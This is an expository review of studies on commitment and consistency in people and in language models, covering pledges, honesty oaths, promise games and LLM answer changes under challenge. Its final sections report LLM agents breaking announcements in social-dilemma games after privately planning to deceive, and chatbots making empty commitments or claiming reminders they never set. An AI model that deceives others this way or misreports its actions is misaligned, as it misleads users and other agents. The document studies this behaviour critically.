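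However, sunk costs can influence a model without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a classic sunk-cost problem and an edited version of it. In all 2,000 responses, Jev declined to invest. But when money had already been spent, the average probability it assigned to investing rose from 1% to 6–7% in the original problem and from 0% to just over 9% in the edited version. An increase this size would rarely change the decision when a model is so sure of its answer, but it might in a closer case.

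### When someone disputes the answer

Another sign of commitment would be a tendency to keep a stated answer despite contrary evidence. Researchers can measure how much the stated answer itself contributes to this tendency by hiding that answer from the model and asking again.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* used two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then asked the model for a final answer, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx." Most prompts also contained advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy.

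After receiving advice, Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, changed 13% of its answers when they were visible to it and 33% when they were hidden. When the advice disagreed with its answer, those rates rose to 39% and 85%. It never changed a visible answer after neutral advice. Showing the model its answer also raised its confidence, although this gave it no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when the answers were visible.

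The researchers gave the model an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes displayed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed 75% of the wrong answers and 9% of the correct ones, so it was not simply copying the displayed answers.

The researchers also compared the model with an ideal reasoner that weighs its own confidence against the adviser's accuracy. If *c* is the initial confidence and *r* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, the ideal confidence afterwards is:

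*c*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*r*]

If an ideal reasoner is 75% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it would lower an ideal reasoner's. At that rate, confidence in this example would fall to about 27%, and the model would switch.

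An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information, but Gemma still switched to such an adviser's answer more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 77%. The adviser's answer may have had extra influence because Gemma's own answer was hidden, leaving the adviser's as the only one in view. That cannot be the whole explanation, because advice that agreed with the hidden answer had only slightly more influence than it should have had. The model was therefore too reluctant to change an answer it could see and too quick to accept disagreement, and a general drive for consistency explains only the reluctance.

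Several opponents can also have more influence than one. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) exposed agents to peers who disagreed with them about green energy. Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to change its answer only when more than 70% of its peers opposed it, while GPT-4o-mini did so at 40% to 50%. How readily the agents changed their answers also depended on whether they had started with "yes" or "no."

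### Source authority and internal uncertainty

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied both the source of a challenge and the evidence behind it. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four of the claims were clearly false (for example, that 5G signals break bonds in DNA). Another four exaggerated a real effect, and the last four were roughly right but too absolute (for example, that walking more than 7,500 steps a day has no further benefit).

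Each model then generated a statement contradicting its own view. The researchers attributed this statement to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization (level 4). They also attached one of four kinds of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people (level 1) to a large randomized trial (level 4). The prompt reminded the model of its earlier rating and reasons, and asked it to rate the claim again. Qi and Lerman called their measure trust elasticity:

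trust elasticity = points moved toward the challenge ÷ (source level × evidence level)

A two-point move scores 2 if a Reddit user cites the pilot study, but 0.125 if the World Health Organization cites the trial. A high score therefore means weak challenges were enough to move the model.

| Model | Clearly false claims | Exaggerated claims | Absolute claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
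| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Llama's rating of a claim about stretching before exercise moved from one end of the scale to the other when a Reddit user cited the pilot study. The models were more resistant on clearly false claims, but dividing by the strength of the challenge overstates their resistance. Qi and Lerman report that average ratings moved as much as one to two points toward these claims when the source was the World Health Organization.

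Authority influenced some models more than others. For each claim, the researchers compared lower-ranking sources with higher-ranking ones that offered the same weak evidence. On the median claim, GPT-4o's position shifted more for the higher-ranking source in 75% of these comparisons, and Llama's in only 25%. A Reddit user had often already shifted Llama's position a long way, so its lower figure does not necessarily mean it was better at judging evidence.

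Some dissonance researchers expect a challenge to strengthen the original belief, as in the 1975 experiment on religious belief. Qi and Lerman call some of the models' responses a "backfire" of this kind, but their averages for each claim moved toward the challenge in all but a few cases. Their experiment cannot show whether a stated position slowed this movement, because every prompt included the model's earlier rating.

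The researchers also tested whether a model's internal uncertainty was related to how far its attitude shifted. For Qwen and Llama, they could read the probability of each of the seven ratings and measure how widely it was spread across them. Shifts were larger in Qwen when its stated confidence exceeded the certainty implied by these probabilities (a correlation of 0.18), and in Llama when the spread changed more after the challenge (0.19). Neither measure was reliably correlated with shifts in the other model.

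Correlations of this size account for less than 4% of the variation in the score. They also come from repeated tests of the same 12 claims, so they are less certain than the number of data points suggests. Llama's measure also partly describes the change of position it is supposed to explain, because it compares the probabilities before and after the challenge, and those probabilities determine the new rating.

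## Public commitments, pledges and promises in people

An earlier answer can influence a language model while the answer remains in the model's context window. When a person states a position, other people may also remember it, and an audience can influence what the person does next in several ways.

Suppose a woman tells her colleagues that she will finish a report by Friday. If she misses the deadline, her reputation may suffer because they trust her less, and her manager might impose a sanction, such as withholding a bonus. A colleague might monitor her by asking on Wednesday how the report is going. This could help even if nobody would mind a delay, because the question reminds her of the deadline. She might feel guilty about letting down someone who had set aside the weekend to read the report. She might also be reluctant to seem inconsistent, even to people who don't need the report.

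Most public commitments involve several of these pressures at once. Researchers can separate some of them by hiding who made a statement, destroying the record of it or changing who is counting on it.

### Writing down a judgment

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) adapted Asch's conformity experiment to compare private commitments with public ones. It tested 101 students, and on two thirds of the trials everyone else appeared to choose the same wrong line. In the face-to-face version, the others were actors. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed choices as lights on a panel.

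Some students wrote down their own judgment before learning what the others had chosen. The table shows the average number of times students gave the same wrong answer as the others. Each figure comes from only 11 to 13 students.

| How students first recorded their judgment | Errors, anonymous | Errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| On a pad that they erased after each trial | 3.90 | Not tested |
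| On an unsigned sheet that they later threw away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| On a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Students who used the erasable pad made about a third fewer errors than those who wrote nothing, although they knew that nobody else would see what they had written. Deutsch and Gerard thought these students wanted to be true to themselves, and also noted that the pad stopped them from misremembering their first judgment after seeing the others' choices.

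In the anonymous version, signing a sheet for the experimenter reduced errors by about three quarters, but so did writing on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students with unsigned sheets felt as if others could see what they had written. Or the students may not have wanted to finish with a page of judgments they had abandoned. The pad left no such page, although it showed the original judgment when students gave their answer.

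In the face-to-face condition, students who signed their sheets made more errors than those who did not, the opposite of what Deutsch and Gerard had predicted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a lasting record helps people stand by a judgment, but much weaker evidence that an audience adds to that effect.

An audience can also make people less likely to stand by their own judgment. In another anonymous condition, Deutsch and Gerard promised theater tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Students wrote nothing down first and made an average of 12.47 errors, about twice as many as without the prize, even though repeating the others' wrong answers could only reduce their group's chance of winning. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling obligated to the other members of their group, which nobody did in the condition without a prize.

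### Announcing goals and reporting progress

People may pursue a goal for months, which gives an audience time to check on them, whereas judging a line takes a few seconds. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, pooled 138 randomized studies of programs that encouraged people to track their progress, for example by weighing themselves or counting their steps. On average, the programs improved goal attainment by d = 0.40. The effect was 0.55 when people tracked their progress in public, such as by weighing themselves in a weight-loss class, 0.47 when they tracked it in private but reported the results to someone, and 0.19 when they kept the results to themselves.

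These comparisons are between different studies, and a program with a weekly class may also offer better advice or more encouragement. Harkin and colleagues suggested that public tracking might work through commitment, accountability, a wish to look good or a wish to please the researchers, and they called for experiments that directly compare public and private tracking. Exaggerated self-reports are unlikely to explain the overall benefit, since the average effect was larger on objective measures of goal attainment (0.44) than on self-reports (0.34).

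The size of the overall benefit is uncertain. The trim-and-fill correction for publication bias cut the estimate from 0.40 to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues thought this correction was too severe, because the method can overcorrect when results vary as widely as these did. The average was 0.33 among studies with at least 35 people per group.

A person can also announce a goal without anyone checking on it later. In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) argued that this can reduce effort when the goal is to become a certain kind of person, such as a lawyer. According to their theory, people pursue an identity by collecting signs that they already have it. Passing an exam is one such sign, and so is having other people notice an intention to study hard. Someone who gets this recognition may feel closer to being a lawyer and so feel less need to study.

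In the first experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter read some students' intentions and told the others that the page was in the questionnaire by mistake and would be thrown away. Students whose intentions she had read later reported acting on them on 1.92 days on average, compared with 2.70 for the others.

The second experiment measured effort directly. Law students stated how strongly they intended to make the most of educational opportunities, and then had 45 minutes to work on criminal cases but could stop early. Students whose answers the experimenter had looked at worked for about 42 minutes on average, compared with 46 for students who had dropped their answers into a box unread. The average could exceed 45 minutes because students were allowed to finish the case they were working on.

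A third experiment tested whether this happens only to people who care about the identity. Students could stop watching a 40-minute video of a therapy session whenever they liked. Some were aspiring clinical psychologists who were willing to change universities for better training. These students watched for 39 minutes if their intention to study such videos had gone unnoticed, and for 28 minutes if the experimenter had read it. Less committed students watched for about 31 minutes either way. In the last experiment, law students who had told a small group about their intentions felt more like lawyers afterwards than those who had rated landscape pictures instead.

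The four results are consistent with each other, but the evidence is limited. The difference of 11 minutes comes from only 13 people. Among all the aspiring clinical psychologists, the difference was about five minutes, and it was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. There appears to be no published direct replication of any of the four experiments.

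Howard Klein and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion in *When goals are known* (2020), which reports four studies of how an audience's status affects commitment to a goal. Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019) describes an experiment in which 171 students repeatedly moved a slider on a screen to the number 50 and then set a goal for a second round. A lab assistant looked at some of the students' goals. He sometimes wore a suit and introduced himself as a doctoral student and an expert on the topic. At other times he wore casual clothes and introduced himself as a community college student with a part-time job.

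Students who showed their goal to the supposed expert felt more committed to it and performed better than the rest, while those who showed it to the community college student did no better than those who showed it to nobody. In a similar experiment, students cared more about what the assistant thought of them when he seemed to have higher status, and those who cared more were more likely to reach their goal. Klein and colleagues also followed 292 students for a semester and found that those who told a higher-status person their target grade were more likely to achieve it than those who told a lower-status person.

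These results suggest that concern for reputation explains the effect. If people wanted to be consistent with what they had said, or if showing a goal to anyone made it easier to remember, showing it to the casually dressed assistant should have helped too. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much students cared about the assistant's opinion, so the evidence for this explanation is partly correlational. The assistant in the suit also claimed to be an expert, which may have led students to take the task more seriously.

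Ohio State University presents these studies as contradicting the 2009 experiments, but both sets of findings could be right. Moving a slider has little to do with a person's identity, so announcing a slider goal brings no recognition that could replace the work. But grades and careers are closer to identity, and Klein and colleagues also found an advantage there in telling someone of higher status. People would probably do best to share a goal with someone whose opinion matters to them and who will ask about it later, although nobody seems to have tested those two conditions separately.

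### Pledges to recycle

Environmental campaigns often ask people to sign a pledge, usually with no penalty for breaking it. In *Commitment and Behavior Change*, Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) meta-analyzed studies of such commitments. They concluded that commitments change behavior in both the short and the long term, most clearly when compared with control groups. They also described earlier results as mixed and said researchers still needed to find out why commitments work.

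*Using pledges to improve the effectiveness of environmental information campaigns* (Alonso-Paulí, Balart and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually long field study that recorded waste sorting in real time, with a sample of 1,519. Offering people a pledge to sign as part of a recycling campaign raised participation in sorting by about 5 percentage points over more than four years. The gain was 9 to 10 points in the first 15 weeks and still 3 to 4.5 points about three to four years after signing.

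People were probably no longer thinking about their signature after three years. The pledge may have influenced them only for the first few months, by which time some had formed a habit of sorting their waste. A promise to do something once, such as attending a meeting, would not benefit from habit.

Publication bias may make pledges look more effective than they are. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (2023) combined ten meta-analyses, covering 430 studies of various interventions, and found an average effect of 0.31 without correcting for this bias. In research on if-then plans and progress tracking, the correction cut estimated effects by about half or more, and there is no obvious reason why environmental research would be free of the problem.

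### Honesty pledges

A pledge to be honest is harder to test, because researchers have to give people a chance to cheat without making them feel watched. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely did this by giving students number puzzles and letting some of them destroy their answer sheets and report how many they had solved. Two participants, chosen at random, received $10 for each puzzle. Before starting, the students tried to recall either ten books they had read in high school or the Ten Commandments. After recalling books, students who could cheat claimed to have solved 4.2 puzzles, compared with 3.1 for students whose answers the experimenters checked. After recalling the Ten Commandments, students who could cheat claimed 2.8.

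Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication with 4,674 people in 19 laboratories. Among participants who could cheat, those who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books, with a plausible range from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. In the original experiment, the commandments group claimed about 1.4 fewer. This kind of moral reminder therefore appears to have little or no effect on cheating.

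Another experiment in the 2008 paper tested something closer to a pledge than recalling the Ten Commandments. Students signed a statement that the test fell under their university's honor system, and they did not inflate their scores even though their universities had no such system. The replication did not cover this experiment, so it remains a small study without direct support.

The best-known claim about honesty pledges was that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported this in 2012. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with more than 13,000 customers of an American car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles, although higher mileage could mean a higher premium.

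*Please be Honest and Provide Evidence*, a study of insurance fraud by other researchers, cites this result as evidence that honesty statements deter lying. It also describes a test in which people completed word fragments such as "_ _ R A L". Those who had signed first produced an average of 1.40 words related to morality, compared with 0.87 in the control group, which seemed to show that signing early brings moral standards to mind.

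In 2020, Ariella Kristal and colleagues, including all five of the original researchers, reported six further experiments in which signing at the top made no difference. One of these, with 1,235 people, was a direct replication of an earlier laboratory experiment. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed greatly in mileage before anyone signed the form, which should not happen when a large sample is divided at random.

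In 2021, the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Customers' supposed mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas in real data most people drive moderate distances and a few drive very far. The journal retracted the paper that year. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. In 2023, Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments, which Gino had handled. She has also denied falsifying data.

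The retracted paper's main claim was about when people sign, so its failure leaves open whether people who sign a pledge are more honest than people who sign nothing. The largest test of that question is *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States for an online game. According to Emma Young's article for the British Psychological Society, participants earned money through small tasks and then reported how much they had made. They owed 35% tax on whatever they reported, and nothing happened to those who lied.

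The researchers tested 21 oaths, which 44 experts had proposed and selected, against a group that made no oath. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved tax evasion. Neither the experts nor members of the public correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer.

Zickfeld and colleagues concluded that an oath's content matters. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a significant gain and eleven did not, but that split probably exaggerates how much content matters. The smallest significant gain was 4.5 points, so an oath with a true benefit of 3 or 4 points could easily have counted as a failure. The best result out of 21 is also likely to be partly luck. An organization that wants to use the best oath should therefore expect a somewhat smaller benefit, and it would need to find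 out whether an oath about taxes in a game works for, say, expense claims.

Other experiments have found weaker or less consistent effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of studies in several countries in which a standard oath reduced dishonesty by only d = 0.13 on average and increased it in one study. The researchers suggest that some people react against being told how to behave. They also note that earlier studies, especially field studies, had found no evidence that oaths work. These findings matter for professions that already use oaths. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) mentions one for business graduates and another that Dutch bankers take.

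People may also interpret an oath as allowing some lies. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a game in which management students could gain by sending another player a false message. Dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when students were offered an oath to tell the truth, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The oath more than halved selfish lies but had less effect on lies that benefited both players. The students may have understood it as a promise not to cheat anyone rather than a promise to tell the truth.

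An oath commits a person to a rule, but loyalty to someone else can conflict with that rule. For example, someone who has promised to protect a friend may lie to keep that promise. *Committed Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis, found that people who committed to a norm, for example by signing an oath, became slightly more honest, whereas people who felt committed to someone else or interacted with them became slightly less honest. The later series of studies on oaths found that commitment to another person had no effect on dishonesty, so the evidence that it makes people less honest is mixed.

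### Keeping one's word and meeting expectations

People often keep promises even when breaking them would bring no penalty. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) studied why, using a game for two strangers, here called Anna and Ben. Anna can end the game at once, which gives them $5 each, or she can trust Ben to choose between two options.

| Ben's choice | Ben receives | Anna receives |
|---|---|---|
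| Keep the money | $14 | $0 |
| Roll a die | $10 | $12 with a probability of five in six, otherwise $0 |

Rolling the die costs Ben $4 and gives Anna $10 on average. The die also protects him from blame, because if Anna ends up with nothing, she cannot tell whether he kept the money or she was unlucky. The players were anonymous and had no later dealings with each other, so Ben had little reason to worry about his reputation or punishment.

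Without messages, 44% of the people in Ben's position chose to roll. When they could first send Anna a message, 67% rolled, and many of the messages contained a promise to do so. More people in Anna's position also trusted Ben with the choice, 74% compared with 56% without messages.

Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt aversion, the idea that people dislike giving others less than they expect. Let *p* be the probability that Ben thinks Anna assigns to his rolling. She then expects an average of 10*p* dollars, and if he keeps the money, she gets nothing. If *g* is how much each dollar of her disappointment bothers him, he should roll when:

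*g* × 10*p* > 4

Suppose *g* is 0.5. If Ben thinks Anna sees a 60% chance that he will roll, his guilt is equivalent to losing $3, and he keeps the money. If a promise raises her expectation to 90%, his guilt is equivalent to losing $4.50, and he rolls. On this account, the promise matters only because it changes what Anna expects. In support of this account, people who thought their partner expected them to roll were more likely to do so.

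But people may also dislike breaking their word, regardless of what anyone expects. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, a promise both raised Anna's expectations and meant that Ben had given his word, so the result fits either explanation. The correlation with expectations doesn't show which is correct, because people who have already decided to roll may assume that their partner expects it.

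Christoph Vanberg (2008) separated the explanations by switching partners. Pairs of players exchanged messages before they knew which of them would make the decision, and many promised to roll if chosen. Half of the decision-makers then received a new partner. They knew about the switch and could see what the new partner had been promised, but the new partner did not know about the switch.

A new partner who had received a promise therefore expected as much as the original one, although the decision-maker had never promised that person anything. If people cared only about expectations, the switch should have made no difference. About three quarters of decision-makers rolled when they faced the person they had made a promise to, compared with little more than half when they faced someone who had received a promise from another player. Their beliefs about what their partner expected were similar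 in both cases.

Vanberg's experiment shows that people care about keeping their own word, but it does not rule out that expectations matter too. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer later used a random device to vary how confident the recipient of a promise could be that it would be kept. People were more likely to keep a promise when the recipient had more reason to count on it. The two results are compatible if people feel responsible mainly for expectations they raised themselves. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport would then feel bound to do it, and more so if the friend has not booked a taxi, but would feel much less bound if a neighbor had made the friend that promise instead.

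These experiments are good evidence that promises can work without reputation, sanctions or monitoring. However, the sums were small, and promising did not change everyone's behaviour. Many people chose to roll without having promised anything, and in Vanberg's experiment about a quarter of those who had made their partner a promise broke it for a small gain.

### Contracts with a penalty

Most of the pledges described so far carry no penalty for breaking them beyond guilt or embarrassment. The McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, a health website, calls such an arrangement a "soft commitment device," meaning a written pledge, contract or spoken agreement that another person witnesses and that involves no money. Under a commitment contract, by contrast, people who fail lose something, so the contract needs a clear test of success and someone with the power to collect the penalty.

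Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) tested a contract of this kind with smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered them a savings account that paid no interest. They could deposit money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and a related chemical. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer opened an account. But smokers who received the offer, whether or not they opened an account, were on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months, after the contract had ended and money was no longer at stake.

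If the offer helped only the 11% who opened an account, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11). That is a large effect, but it applies to people who were willing to risk their own money and were probably more determined to quit than most. The trial also had no group that signed a promise to quit without putting down a deposit, so it cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of making a formal commitment.

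Low take-up limits what such contracts can achieve. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) offered smokers connected with an American pharmacy company either a reward of about $800 for quitting or a similar program in which $150 of the money was their own deposit. Ninety percent accepted the reward program, but only 14% accepted the deposit program. After six months, 15.7% of all those offered the reward program had quit, compared with 10.2% of those offered the deposit program and 6% of those who received the usual help. Among people who would have accepted either program, however, the researchers estimated that the share who quit was 13 percentage points higher with the deposit than with the reward.

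## Promises made by language-model agents

People who sign a deposit contract lose money if they break their word. Most experiments on promises between language-model agents involve no such penalty, so they test whether an announcement alone influences an agent's choice.

### The announcement game

Suppose five diners agree to split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the person eating it, while a cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner announces what they will order and then orders privately, with no penalty for ordering something else. The table shows what one diner gains after paying a fifth of the bill.

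| What the other four order | Gain from ordering cheap | Gain from ordering expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $3.00 | $6.80 |
| Expensive | −$1.80 | $2.00 |

A diner gains $3.80 more from the expensive dish whatever the others order, because it brings $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to that diner's share of the bill. But if all five order it, each gains $2 instead of the $3 they would gain if all ordered the cheap dish. Each diner therefore has a reason to say they will order the cheap dish, in the hope that the others will order it, and then order the expensive one. Economists call such announcements cheap talk, because a diner loses nothing by making or breaking one.

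### Announcements chosen by the researchers

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on this game and five others. In the bar game, going out pays only if fewer than half the agents go. In the volunteer game, each agent does best if someone else volunteers, but all of them lose $5 if nobody does. In the other three games, each agent chooses a number from 0 to 5: how many tokens to put into a shared pot, how many fish to take from a lake whose stock collapses if the group takes too many, or how much effort to put into a project that pays according to the lowest effort in the group.

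The researchers tested one model at a time. The prompt listed what the model and the other agents had supposedly announced, then asked for the model's actual choice. The model had announced nothing itself; the researchers supplied every possible announcement in turn, for groups of three to five agents. They counted an announcement as broken whenever the model's choice differed from it, which happened in 56.6% of cases on average.

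That figure should be compared with the rate expected by chance. A model that ignored its own announcements would still match some of them by accident. It would break 50% in the three games with two options and 83.3% in the three games with six, an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7% and had the expected rate in every game, so its supposed announcements apparently made no difference to its choices.

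The lower overall average suggests that announcements had some influence on other models. Qwen3-30B broke only 29.4% of its promises, and none in the shared-pot game. Announcements could also have the reverse effect, as in the bar game with three or four agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced every time.

Shi and colleagues sorted the broken announcements by who would gain if the other agents kept theirs. The last column shows how often models broke an announcement in each way when the situation allowed it.

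| Type | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Does not lose | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Gains | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Does not gain | 19.3% |

Some of the win-win cases are hardly betrayals. In one, an agent has announced that it will take two fish, and two others have announced four each. The total of ten would exceed the limit of nine and leave everyone with nothing. If the agent takes one fish instead, it breaks its word but prevents that outcome.

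The first two rates come from different games, so the gap between them isn't good evidence that models avoid harming others. The dinner and shared-pot games offer no win-win opportunities, and the bar and volunteer games offer no selfish ones. Models also differed within a single game. In the dinner game, GPT-5 broke every announcement of a cheap dish and kept every announcement of an expensive one. Llama 3.3 70B broke every announcement of an expensive dish, which saved the other diners money, but broke only between a fifth and a third of its announcements of a cheap one.

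The game and the model affected the average rate far more than group size did. The rate changed by about one percentage point between three and five agents, and tests with up to ten agents in the two-option games showed no clear trend.

Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the explanations that accompanied the broken announcements. By its scores, about half did not mention the announcement. The share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues infer that most promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of payoff, not deliberate deception. But the agents were prompted for only brief reasoning, and a short explanation can leave out something that influenced the choice.

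The prompt also told the models to maximize their payout and never asked them to keep their word, so a high rate of broken promises may just mean they followed instructions. The researchers argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break one of its own. Vanberg's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people were much more likely to keep promises they had made themselves than promises someone else had made to their partner.

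### Announcements the agents wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much the same team, groups of five agents played the same six games for 10 rounds, this time writing their own announcements. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, read the others' and chose their actions privately. Afterwards they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated how much they trusted one another. The software added these ratings to the next round's planning prompt.

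The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 96.7% | 98.4% | 26.7% |
| Bar | 49.3% | 98.6% | 36.6% |
| Fishing | 74.2% | 10.1% | 53.8% |
| Volunteer | 29.2% | 65.7% | 61.9% |
| Shared pot | 25.5% | 87.6% | 19.8% |
| Joint project | 15.3% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude's perfect record came in the joint project, where an agent that expects the others to make full effort does best by doing the same, so Claude would have gained nothing by breaking its word.

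Agents that broke an announcement had usually planned in private to break it. The share of broken announcements planned this way was about 79% across all 18 combinations of game and model, and above 90% in the most deceptive conditions, such as the dinner game with GPT-5.2 or Llama. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, where only 4.5% were planned. Agents there mostly changed their choice after reading what the others had announced.

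The prompts made it easy for agents to say one thing and do another, which may partly explain why these plans look like premeditated deceit. In the planning step, each agent had to state what it would do and, separately, what it would say in public. The final prompt repeated both statements, and the agent usually followed the plan rather than the announcement. Self-conditioning on the plan could produce this result. Deleting the plan before the final choice would show how much of the pattern depends on having it in the context window.

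Agents did not always hurt anyone when they broke an announcement. In the dinner game, the Llama agents almost always announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned an average of $2.99 each. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned $2.00.

With experience, some agents became more truthful but no more cooperative. In the first round, Claude agents broke every announcement about which dish they would order at dinner. They broke 6% in the second round and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Their earnings stayed close to $2.00, so they had kept ordering the expensive dish and had mostly stopped announcing the cheap one. The same thing happened when Claude and GPT-5.2 played together. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5 as their announcements became accurate, but their earnings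 did not increase.

In other mixed groups, earnings were unequal. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 per dinner, while the others earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues argue that this happens because Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments and orders the cheap dish when they announce it, whereas GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding cheap talk.

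The other results fit this explanation poorly. In the all-Llama groups, agents kept ordering the cheap dish while all the others announced the expensive one, so they can hardly have been relying on those announcements. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $4.38 and the GPT-5.2 agents $1.53. Llama may order the cheap dish more readily in some groups than in others, whatever the other agents announce. Researchers could test this by changing the other agents' announcements while keeping their orders the same.

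### Promises that were impossible when made

In these games an agent could always have done what it announced. A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to do so, because its software runs the model only when the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise that the agent has no means of keeping an empty commitment. A promise to email a summary is empty if the agent has no email tool, and a promise to remember an allergy is empty if it has no memory between sessions. An agent can also promise that a colleague will call even though it cannot pass the request to anyone.

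An empty commitment, which the agent has no means to keep, can be detected immediately by comparing it with the agent's tools and memory. Detecting a broken promise requires waiting to see what the agent does. The same comparison exposes two related failures. An agent may claim to have set a reminder when it has not, or it may promise a reminder and never use the scheduling tool it has. In the second case, the agent could have kept its promise, but only by using the tool, because promising a reminder does not schedule one.

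Tang and colleagues gave four open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 293 requests to do something later. The table shows how often a reply contained at least one of these failures when the prompt did not explain what the agent could do between messages.

| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and document search | 32.8% |
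| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a lasting memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to refer requests to staff | 23.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of cases without tools. It usually told the user plainly that it could not do what they wanted, and never claimed to have done something it had not. However, it also graded the replies, including its own.

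The rates for the smaller models depend heavily on the requests, more than half of which were handwritten. Without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of the handwritten requests, 26.2% of those taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. The automatic grader was also too strict. Allowing for its false alarms lowers the 45.9% rate, though to no less than 31.5%.

The researchers tried three remedies. The first gave the model a short statement of the facts, such as that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. The second told the model to use the right tool or else say no. In the third, the grader checked each finished reply, and the model rewrote any that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

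| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructing the agent | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it corrects only the words. The user learns that no reminder exists and still has no reminder.

### A manager's words and decisions

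What agents say can be a poor predictor of what they do, even when they have made no promises. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which Llama 3.3 70B played every role. A founder put varying pressure on a manager, who reviewed two traders in writing and divided 2.0 units of capital between them. When the founder's instructions tied capital to performance, the average gap between the traders' allocations rose from 0.55 to 0.85 units. Yet only 0.3% of the manager's messages contained an explicit threat to take capital away, and the rate stayed below 1% at every level of pressure.

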